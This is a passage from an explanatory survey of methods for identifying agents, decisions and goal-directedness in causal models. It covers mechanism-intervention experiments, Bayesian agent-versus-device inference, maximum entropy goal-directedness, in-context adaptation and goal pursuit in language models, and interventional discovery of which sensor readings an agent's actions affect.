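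The modeller can check strategic relevance using the graph alone, by giving the variable an extra cause. The variable's mechanism is relevant if an agent that already knows its observations and its choice could still learn something about the utilities its decision affects from the value of the extra cause. Algorithm 3 then draws an arrow from the mechanism to the decision rule. The arrow is terminal if the variable is one of the agent's own utilities and the decision affects it by some route that doesn't pass through another of those utilities.

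Hammond and colleagues give an example with two agents. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer them a job. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If only hard workers go to university, the firm should hire graduates and reject everyone else. If only lazy workers go, it should do the opposite. The worker's rule is therefore relevant to the firm's. The firm's rule is also relevant to the worker's, because university is costly and only worthwhile if it improves the chance of a job, so the arrows between the two rules form a loop. The share of hard workers in the population is relevant to the firm but not to the worker, who already knows their own temperament.

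*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the graph to measure how robust such a dependence is. The measure is the smallest number of variables that someone would have to intervene on to remove an agent's incentive to adapt to a given mechanism. For the mouse and the ice, the number is one, because fixing the mouse's position is enough.

### The correctness theorem and its assumptions

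Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the correct influence diagram, including the arrows, the type of each variable and the division into agents. The theorem requires the system to be a causal game that meets five assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions and utilities are all linked through the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
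2. Agents always choose the best available rule, in every situation and after every mechanism intervention. This implies that they find out about the interventions.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent picks between them by a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable respond to its direct causes in any deterministic way.

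The proof that the procedure finds every decision also describes an experiment. The experimenter takes a path from a decision to one of the agent's utilities and makes each variable on it copy the one before, so the agent chooses 1 to get a utility of 1. The experimenter then reverses how the utility responds, and the agent switches to 0. If the experimenter cuts off all the decision's effects, every choice is equally good and the agent has no reason to switch. Assumption 3 is needed here because an agent that switched without a reason would appear to be responding to the experiment.

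No real mouse meets the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a given decision. The model must include either a utility that the decision affects or a variable through which the decision affects that utility. Whichever variable is included must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also label variables as decisions when they are not.

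The procedure can miss an agent if the first assumption fails. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a red agent and a blue agent each make a choice that affects the other's utility. The red agent's choice doesn't affect its own utility, but its decision rule does, because the blue agent adapts to that rule. People who keep their promises to build a reputation benefit in much the same way. The procedure labels the red agent's choice and utility as chance variables. It also goes wrong when a person and a robot share a utility, a case the section on counting agents discusses.

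### Whether the procedure presupposes its answer

Assumption 4 appears to contain part of the theorem's conclusion. Kenton and colleagues use the other assumptions to prove that every decision gets an incoming terminal edge, but they rely on Assumption 4 alone to show that nothing else does. The theorem is therefore no reason to believe that the procedure avoids finding decisions where there are none.

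Kenton and colleagues present Assumption 4 as a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, countries differ in altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way everywhere. Agents are exceptions because their decision rules respond to other mechanisms. Under Assumption 4, they are the only exceptions of one particular kind.

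The purpose test already rules out many other candidates. Suppose a technician wets the mouse's floor more on days when there is less cheese, because a checklist says so. The ice then responds to the cheese, but it would respond in the same way if the mouse's position made no difference to whether it ate, so the arrow fails the purpose test. If the technician instead adjusted the ice to help the mouse eat, the arrow would pass, and the procedure would label the mouse's position as a decision. That label is reasonable in a model that omits the technician, just as it was reasonable to label the thermometer as a decision in a model that omitted the blueprint.

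Something would violate Assumption 4 if it adapted for the sake of its effects but did not deserve to be called a decision. Evolution is the obvious candidate, and MacDermott and colleagues mention a species that grows warmer fur over many generations of cold. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, accepts this kind of case as a decision and describes a spinal reflex as reflecting "an agentic decision by evolution". Readers who find that description absurd will think that Assumption 4 is false. For those who accept it, the assumption is close to a definition of a decision. In either case, the procedure presupposes what a decision is, and experiments then determine which variables qualify.

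The division into ordinary variables and mechanisms is a more worrying assumption. Everitt was replying to a comment by the researcher Ryan Carey on Kenton and colleagues' announcement of the paper. Carey argued that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables, but that applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt pointed to the two-round derivation, in which the division comes from the structure of a repeated game. This is a good answer for mice and gamblers who face the same situation repeatedly, but it helps less with a general who fights one decisive battle.

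Another commenter on Kenton and colleagues' announcement objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event. For example, someone who gets food poisoning at a restaurant may never go back. The graph would represent this as an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 treats as an error. The modeller can avoid the error by counting the bad meal as an observation, so that the policy is "go unless it has made me ill" and never changes. Whether a policy has changed can therefore depend on how the modeller describes it.

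### How many experiments a realistic system would need

The full procedure requires a very large number of experiments. One contrast is enough to establish an arrow, but ruling one out means trying every combination of the other variables. Even if all mechanisms are deterministic, the mouse's position has four possible mechanisms: it can match the choice, reverse it, always be left or always be right. Eating also has four, and the choice has two. This comes to 640 experimental settings for a model with three ordinary variables, and in many of them the mouse has to learn from scratch. For a chain of ten two-valued variables, the same count gives about 4 billion settings.

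Zac Kenton guessed in the discussion that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but testing each pair may require a huge number of settings.

More efficient methods exist for part of the task. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the arrows among N variables if the experimenter can randomise any number of them at once. Each experiment randomises about half of the variables, which tests every pair with one variable in each half. Choosing different halves each time soon covers all the pairs. For 1,000 variables this takes 10 experiments, compared with 999 if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time.

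The result assumes that there are no loops or hidden common causes, and that each experiment yields enough data to determine exactly which variables are independent. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, so the result applies only to the ordinary variables. But experiments on the mechanisms take the most work. If the agent is a neural network that learns only in training, it has to be retrained for every new setting of a mechanism.

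Testing a specific hypothesis takes much less work. Someone who already suspects that D is the mouse's decision and U its utility can get good evidence from the four experiments in the table. Modellers can also do the experiments in their heads if they understand the system well enough. In the paper's examples, Kenton and colleagues work out how an ideal agent would respond without running physical experiments. Everitt said that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it helps to know an experiment could be run in principle. A commenter complained that this is hard to reconcile with the paper's frequent references to "empirical data" and "real systems". The complaint seems fair, although a test that is impractical to run in full can still settle arguments about what a claim means.

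### Including the process that made the system

The verdict on a system often depends on whether the modeller includes the process that created it.

| System | Change | Adapts by itself? | Adapts with its creation process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No, unless someone chose the rock |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes, through its designers |
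| Spinal reflex | The body's surroundings differ | No | Yes, through evolution |
| Frozen trained policy | Actions have different effects | No | Yes, through retraining |
| Person | Actions have different effects | Yes | Yes |

The most important case for AI is the frozen policy. Developers often stop adjusting a policy trained by reinforcement learning once training ends. If someone then reverses the controls of the game it learned to play, the policy will keep pressing the same buttons and lose. If the controls had been reversed during training, the training process would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces.

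A frozen policy may be very good at reaching a goal in the conditions it was trained for, but it will not find new ways to reach that goal when conditions change, whereas the training process will. Developers who retrain a system every month to increase some number should therefore expect it to change from version to version in whatever ways increase that number, even if no single version can adapt.

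The yes-or-no answers in the table also don't show how quickly an agent adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring adaptation with mechanism interventions on different timescales, and measuring its quality by how well the agent performs afterwards. They borrow Dennett's classification of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. Everitt has suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for those that are agents in their own right and don't merely inherit agency from whatever made them. He says humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

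### Language models that adapt within a conversation

The 2022 verdict doesn't clearly apply to large language models. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. But the model's next action also depends on its context, the text it receives as input, which includes its instructions and the results of its earlier actions. By 2023, MacDermott and colleagues had placed language models in Dennett's highest category because people can teach them things in the prompt.

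Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran something close to a mechanism intervention on such models. They took computer tasks that a model had solved, identified an assumption behind the solution, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, if the solution saved a file in a particular folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept the instructions and the definition of success the same, and checked that the task was still solvable but that the original solution no longer worked.

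They tested seven models on three sets of tasks. On one set, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Few of the remaining successes avoided the changed component, so most required the model to adapt during the task, without retraining. When the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. This version is closest to Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which assume that the agent knows about the change.

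Agents often had more difficulty revising their strategy than noticing the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents struggle to revise their hypotheses when the hidden rules of an environment drift.

These results show models adapting to a change in how their actions work, which corresponds to changing the mouse's ice. A terminal edge also requires them to adapt to a change in what they value, and the evidence that they can is mixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical reward after each answer and kept all the earlier answers and rewards in the context. They found that the answers improved as the context grew, and concluded that the models were doing reinforcement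 learning without any change to their weights.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether models learn from rewards by giving them false ones. If a model is learning from rewards, labelling its worst attempts as its best should make it worse. Performance improved almost as much with reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards as with true ones. In a further test, six models worked on programming problems while seeing the same past attempts with different rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 showed an improvement that depended on the rewards being true.

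The models mostly seemed to be imitating the attempts they saw. When one model saw no past attempts, it reproduced its earlier worst attempt 0.7% of the time. The rate rose to 2.5% when it saw its past attempts with their true rewards, even though the worst one was labelled with its low score. Reversing that score raised the rate only to 3.0%. Rewards pushed behaviour in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but weakly. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with written summaries, the model reproduced past attempts less often than when it saw none. They leave open whether their findings about performance extend to methods that use such summaries, or to very large models.

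Reversing a displayed score changes a model's utility only if the model values the score. The prompts still described the programming problem, and a model trying to write correct code has good reason to ignore a score that contradicts its own reading of the code. So the experiment is better evidence that the score is not the model's utility than that the model has no utility at all. Still, seeing its worst attempt would hardly make a model that was pursuing correct code more likely to repeat that attempt.

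Whether adapting in context refutes the 2022 verdict depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the full function from contexts to actions, it stays fixed as long as the weights do. A model that works around a read-only folder is then like the mouse that follows the smell of cheese, because its behaviour varies under a fixed rule. If the policy is how the model handles the present task, and the earlier conversation counts as learning, the policy does change. Kwon and colleagues use the second description when they write that the induced policy changes although the weights are fixed. As Abel and colleagues argued, an observer has to choose which changes count as adaptation.

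The second description is more consistent with how Everitt treats humans. A person's capacity to learn is also largely a product of evolution, and we could describe a whole human life as one fixed function from experiences to actions. Everitt still counts humans as proper agents because they adapt without evolving again. By the same standard, a language model that adapts without retraining is an agent in its own right to the extent that it adapts. Kenton and colleagues excluded frozen policies because such policies don't adapt, but that is no longer true in general for language models.

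Training still affects how well a model adapts later. When Singh and colleagues included changed environments in a small model's training, its success rate on new changed tasks rose from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%. Some agents also update their weights while they work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested agents that learned from their own attempts at a series of tasks, both by keeping records in context and by updating their weights. Adding one common form of reinforcement learning improved average performance with every method of managing the context.

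A language model's goal often comes from its prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. It argues that deceptive behaviour in pursuit of an objective from the prompt can't establish agency, because the prompt already explains the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' procedure tests which of the modelled variables adapt to which others, regardless of where an objective came from. If those variables include the instructions, and their writer would have written different ones had the language model responded to them differently, then the instructions are a decision too.

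## Inferring agency from observed behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires an experimenter who can change how the world responds to a system. A biologist watching wild mice on camera usually can't do that, and neither can an auditor who has only a trading program's logs. They must use a record of what the system observed and did to judge whether any variable should be marked as a decision. Methods for this situation test whether the record is easier to predict if we assume that the system pursues a goal.

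### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A *device* is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* is a goal together with the behaviour that best achieves it, apart from some rate of mistakes. An observer who doesn't know which rule or goal applies can average over many of them, giving each a weight in advance. This yields one probability for the observed outputs if the system is a device (M_d) and another if it is an agent (M_g). Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

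P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A falling stone is classified as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the agent description "keep the temperature near the target". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is hard to describe as a device because its rule consists of a huge list of numbers, but it is easy to describe as an agent whose goal is to win.

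Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is directly ahead, which gives 24 possible situations. In the agent models, the object heads for one of the balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability each kind of model assigned to the object's path, so lower values mean better predictions.

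| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

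Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. The device hypothesis gets a probability of 0.92, although a third hypothesis, that every move is random, would have scored 138.6 and beaten both.

The result for the path that changes direction depends heavily on which models the observer considers. The agent models scored 30.3 because they could switch goals partway. Without that option they scored 92.1, and the same path looked like a device's. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their result a subjective probability. The experimenters steered the object themselves, so the results show which description best fits a path, not what was inside the object.

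### Two-way choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues object that this method can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a description of its goal is no shorter than a description of what it does. They add that the method considers only what a system actually does, so an object whose behaviour happens to be optimal, such as the rock that blocks a pipe, may count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues' formulas are simple enough to check both claims.

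A mouse that can't smell the cheese goes left or right each day. If the only goal under consideration is getting the cheese, and the cheese is usually on the right, the device and agent models assign the same probability to every possible record. The probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches, so the objection about small choices is correct in this case.

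A two-way choice can still provide evidence of agency if what the mouse observes varies. If the mouse can smell the cheese and always follows the smell, describing it as a device requires two separate responses, one for each location of the cheese, while describing it as an agent requires only a tendency to go for the cheese. After 100 days, with the cheese on the right on 90 of them, the odds that the mouse is an agent are 9.9 to 1, a probability of 0.91. If the cheese was on the right every day, the probability is still 0.5. Much of this evidence comes from assuming that a device makes mistakes at a different unknown rate in each situation. If devices and agents never make mistakes, a device has only four possible rules to follow, and the probability of agency can't rise above 0.8.

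Suppose the rock could stay put or roll in one of three directions at each step, and the observer considers four goals, including blocking the pipe. After ten steps without movement, the formulas from the grid experiments give a probability of 0.87 that the rock is an agent. This happens because the device models assign "always stay put" no higher prior probability than any other pattern of responses. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. That version would probably classify the rock as a device, because "stay put" has a very short program.

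The ideal version would misclassify an object only if the object followed a long, complicated rule that happened to be optimal, which is very unlikely to arise by luck. AlphaGo's network does follow such a rule, because training selected it. Orseau and colleagues therefore see the network as a strong candidate for agency, whereas Kenton and colleagues would generally count only the training process as an agent. Complicated behaviour that suits a goal is good evidence that something optimised it, but not that the optimisation is continuing.

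### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The modeller must first name one or more candidate decision variables, and either a utility function they might be aimed at or a set of target variables. If given target variables, the method searches over utility functions of those variables. The modeller must also know how the targets depend on the decisions, or be able to test different policies and observe the results.

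The score compares two predictions of the system's behaviour. One assumes that the system is pursuing the utility, perhaps imperfectly, and the other assigns equal probability to every option. To model imperfect pursuit without assuming anything else about the system, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility. With a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures rationality: at zero the policy is completely random, and as β grows it comes to choose the best option every time. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts best:

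MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | what is observed) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β is the policy with rationality β, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. There are two options, so the random prediction has a log probability of log(1/2) = −0.69.

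- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives this a probability of 1, which has a logarithm of 0. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.
- If it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction is also 0.8, reached at β = log 2. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

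MEG measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, not how strongly the system is attached to it. The score is zero for any utility that the decision can't affect, and it doesn't depend on the units of utility or on how much is at stake. For example, if the ice takes the mouse where it meant to go with probability 0.51, going right is only slightly better than going left, but a mouse that always goes right still gets the full 0.69. At 0.5, its choice makes no difference and it scores 0. The maximum score also grows with the number of options, so a high score may only mean that there were more chances to see the system choose well.

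### Whether a rock scores as high as an agent

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score if it is the only optimal policy. A rock can meet this condition if the modeller treats its size as a decision with ten possible values, only one of which blocks the pipe, and assigns a utility of 1 to a blocked pipe. A rock that is certain to have the right size then scores log 10 = 2.30, more than three times the score of the mouse that always finds the cheese.

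Two kinds of additional data would correct this. The modeller could collect many rocks from the same stream. If all ten sizes are equally common, the process that delivers rocks to the pipe is indistinguishable from random choice and scores 0. Alternatively, the modeller could observe pipes of different widths. Suppose half are narrow and half are wide, and each needs a rock of the matching size. A rock of fixed size fits half the time and scores 0, while a plumber who always picks the right rock scores 0.69. Natural variation in the pipes thus provides some of the information that a mechanism intervention would provide in an experiment.

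The score therefore depends on which cases the modeller counts as instances of the same decision, and observing one rock in one pipe isn't enough to determine that. MacDermott and colleagues list dependence on the observed conditions as MEG's main drawback compared with Kenton and colleagues' method, and suggest calculating MEG from behaviour under interventions as a possible solution. They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' method for needing someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. The same causal model can be written with or without these labels, and that method finds an agent only in the labelled version, whereas MEG gives the same answer for both.

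### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

These difficulties arise because every possible behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function. A modeller could mark the ice or the cheese's location as a decision and give it a constant utility, and no observation would contradict the model. Optimality alone therefore can't show which variable is a decision. A utility function that rewards exactly what the system did is instead too specific, and it fits any record perfectly because it is copied from that record.

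MEG gives a constant utility function a score of zero because it doesn't help predict the system's actions. But if the target variables include those actions, a utility function can simply encode the observed behaviour, and every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The modeller can avoid the problem by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables or by penalising complicated utility functions. Either restriction has to come from the modeller, since the data don't supply it.

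Many reasonable goals remain after these are excluded. If the mouse that can't smell always goes right, it may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the right, it may simply like the right-hand square, or it may dislike cheese and believe the cheese is on the left. Kenton and colleagues' own-sake test could tell the first two explanations apart by feeding the mouse equally often wherever it lands. MEG can't do this from the original record. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, and nothing else links the decision to the target, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for eating.

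Their experiments produced a similar ambiguity. A simulated agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, and the researchers widened that region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because a larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the method had to find a utility function instead of being given the true reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares.

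*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The modeller must first choose the decision, the target and the range of conditions, but can then measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of the agent's behaviour. The harder problem is that a goal that predicts behaviour well under those conditions may predict it badly under others.

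### What responses to many conditions reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's policy, its goal and a model of its environment are related. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a goal from a policy and a model. The paper's own result obtains a model from a policy and known goals. Someone who has only watched an agent's behaviour knows at most its policy.

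Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove an earlier result of this kind about agents that cope with many changes to their environment. As a simple example, suppose someone considers getting wet a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella a loss of 0.3, so they take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3. Suppose they then learn that a machine will make it rain with probability *m* and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If they start taking the umbrella when *m* passes 0.125, an observer can infer, without asking them, that they believe the natural chance of rain is 0.2, because 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3.

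The theorem extends this to whole causal models. Suppose an agent is told how its environment has changed and responds optimally every time. The changes must include every way of altering one variable's value independently of the others, and random mixtures of these. The agent's responses then almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of its utility, including those it doesn't observe. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links.

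This is a strong result, but it doesn't help to find the decision, because it assumes that the observer already knows which variable is the decision and what the utility function is. It also requires the decision to affect utility directly, not through other variables in the environment. The umbrella case meets this requirement, but the mouse on the ice doesn't, because the mouse's choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to such cases. An observer also can't see how an agent responds to all these changes just by watching it in its usual surroundings.

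Richens, Abel and colleagues cover agents that act on their environment. Their agents pursue sequences of goals, such as reaching one place and then another. The observer gives the agent a choice between two such sequences and infers from its first move which one is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of 101 goals and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If an action has a particular result 75% of the time, the observer can use their theorem to estimate that probability to within about 0.065. If the agent can only pursue goals that it reaches in a single step, its policy provides no information about these probabilities.

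### Predicting an agent in new conditions

An observer with a more limited record may still be able to rule out some future behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can rule out. They assume that an agent maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the conditions where people have observed the agent. The agent's model may still be one of many that fit those observations, and these models can imply different actions in other conditions.

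In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its utility is the share of patients who recover. Overall, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A always works and B works half the time. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that always brings blood pressure to that level. It seems obvious that the AI will choose A.

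But the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level. A would have an advantage of 0.8 if it worked for all of them and B for none, while B would have an advantage of 0.4 if the reverse were true. Both possibilities are consistent with the AI's observed behaviour, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of patients had already been at the new level, with the same success rates there, A would be better even in the worst case, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose B.

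Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make next. An observer can't rule out any decision if they know only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, or if the agent's real utility might be unrelated to the one they recorded. These bounds on prediction assume nothing about how the agent works except that it has a causal model, so knowing the environment's causal structure can tighten them. But even a perfect record of an agent with a known goal may not be enough to predict its next decision.

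### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

The usual way to test whether a language model pursues a goal is to see how well it does, but this confuses effort with ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given the model's abilities − random result)

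For example, one task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and a model that made full use of its measuring skills would reach 16.5 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, it gains 1 cm out of a possible 1.5 cm, so it scores 1/1.5 = 0.67.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and models could measure them as often as they liked, with random errors of about 10%. The other tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to plan and build them despite random disturbances, and to do all this without being told the heights. To estimate the models' abilities, the researchers tested them on each part separately, then simulated how well they would do on the whole task if they performed each part as well as they had in those tests. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic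 with three, four and five blocks, running each task 30 times.

Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take any. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level that its abilities allowed. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

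Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing a mixture of height and brevity very well, but the score can't distinguish this from a weak pursuit of height.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a distraction that is just as hard to interpret. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to reach a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It might have valued keys, or it might have assumed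 that the key was there for a reason.

Evidence from inside a system can sometimes help. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are separate programs, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. With such a map, a researcher can check whether a wrong move would have been right if the grid matched the map. If so, the move is evidence of a mistaken belief rather than a different goal. However, the maps are coarse, so a mismatch between map and move may also come from a decoding error.

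## Finding which variables the actions reach

Once we know which variable an agent sets, we can ask what else the agent influences. A complete causal graph would show this, but a robot usually starts with just a long list of sensor readings, not all of which respond to its actions. It can find out which ones do by experimenting with its actions.

### Why correlations mislead

Recording what happens after each action isn't enough to show which variables the actions affect. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese always heads towards the cheese, but on the ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Its choice therefore correlates more strongly with the cheese's location, which it can't affect, than with its own position, which it can. If the mouse chose by tossing a coin, its choice would match the cheese's location only half the time, but would still match its own position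 75% of the time.

A hidden common cause can be just as misleading. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a model in which a hidden variable C affects both the agent's action and a *distractor*, a reading that the agent can't affect. For example, a warehouse robot may work faster during the day, and one of its sensors may measure daylight. Suppose that C has a variance of 1 and that:

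- action = C + noise with standard deviation 0.1
- distractor = C + noise with standard deviation 0.1
- next state = action + noise with standard deviation 1

The action then has a correlation of 0.99 with the distractor and 0.71 with the next state. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For normally distributed variables like these, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The action shares about 1.96 nats with the distractor but only 0.35 with the next state, which it does affect (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

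More data would only make these estimates more precise. But if the agent ignored C and drew its actions at random from the same distribution, the actions would share no information with the distractor and would still share 0.35 nats with the next state.

### Interventional Boundary Discovery

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called Interventional Boundary Discovery, or IBD. It looks for the agent's *sphere of influence*, which consists of the readings whose future distribution changes when someone intervenes on the action. It has five steps:

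1. The agent runs 80 episodes of 200 steps with a baseline policy. This policy needs no training. Its actions rise and fall in waves and depend weakly on the state.
2. The agent runs another 80 episodes from the same starting conditions, drawing every action uniformly at random. This cuts any arrow from a hidden cause to the actions.
3. For each reading in each episode, the program calculates the average size of the reading's change over 1, 5 and 10 steps. The longer gaps catch effects that take time to arrive.
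4. For each reading and gap, a t-test compares the 80 baseline averages with the 80 random ones. The program takes the smallest of the reading's three p-values and multiplies it by three, because the reading had three chances to pass.
5. The program applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted readings. Accepted readings get a 1 and the rest get a 0. This list is the *mask*, and the learning algorithm receives only the readings marked 1.

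The correction in step 5 is needed because testing 100 distractors at the usual 5% level would accept about five by chance. For example, with 67 readings, the correction accepts the 17 smallest p-values if the largest of them is at most 17/67 × 0.05, or about 0.013. The whole experiment takes 32,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for the training that follows.

The t-tests check whether a reading changes by a different amount when the actions are random, not whether it follows those actions, so they can miss real effects. Liu and colleagues added six readings whose average level depended on the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not, and IBD found at most 7% of them on average. When they added a second test that compared average levels, IBD found all of them.

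### Results on simulated control tasks

Liu and colleagues tested IBD on six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with 6, 50 or 100 distractors. Some distractors had statistics similar to those of real readings, and others drifted during an episode much as rewards do. Not every task had every number of distractors, so there were 12 settings. The table shows a standard reinforcement learning algorithm's average scores in some of the hardest settings after training on different sets of readings.

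| Task | Distractors | All readings | Chosen by mutual information | IBD mask | True mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah_run | 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| reacher_hard | 100 | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| walker_walk | 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| finger_spin | 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop | 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

By Liu and colleagues' count, the IBD mask did as well as the true mask in 11 of the 12 settings. The hopper is one of the 11, but only because it learned almost nothing with either mask. Masking doesn't always help, since the walker with 50 distractors scored 902 using all the readings and 792 using the IBD mask.

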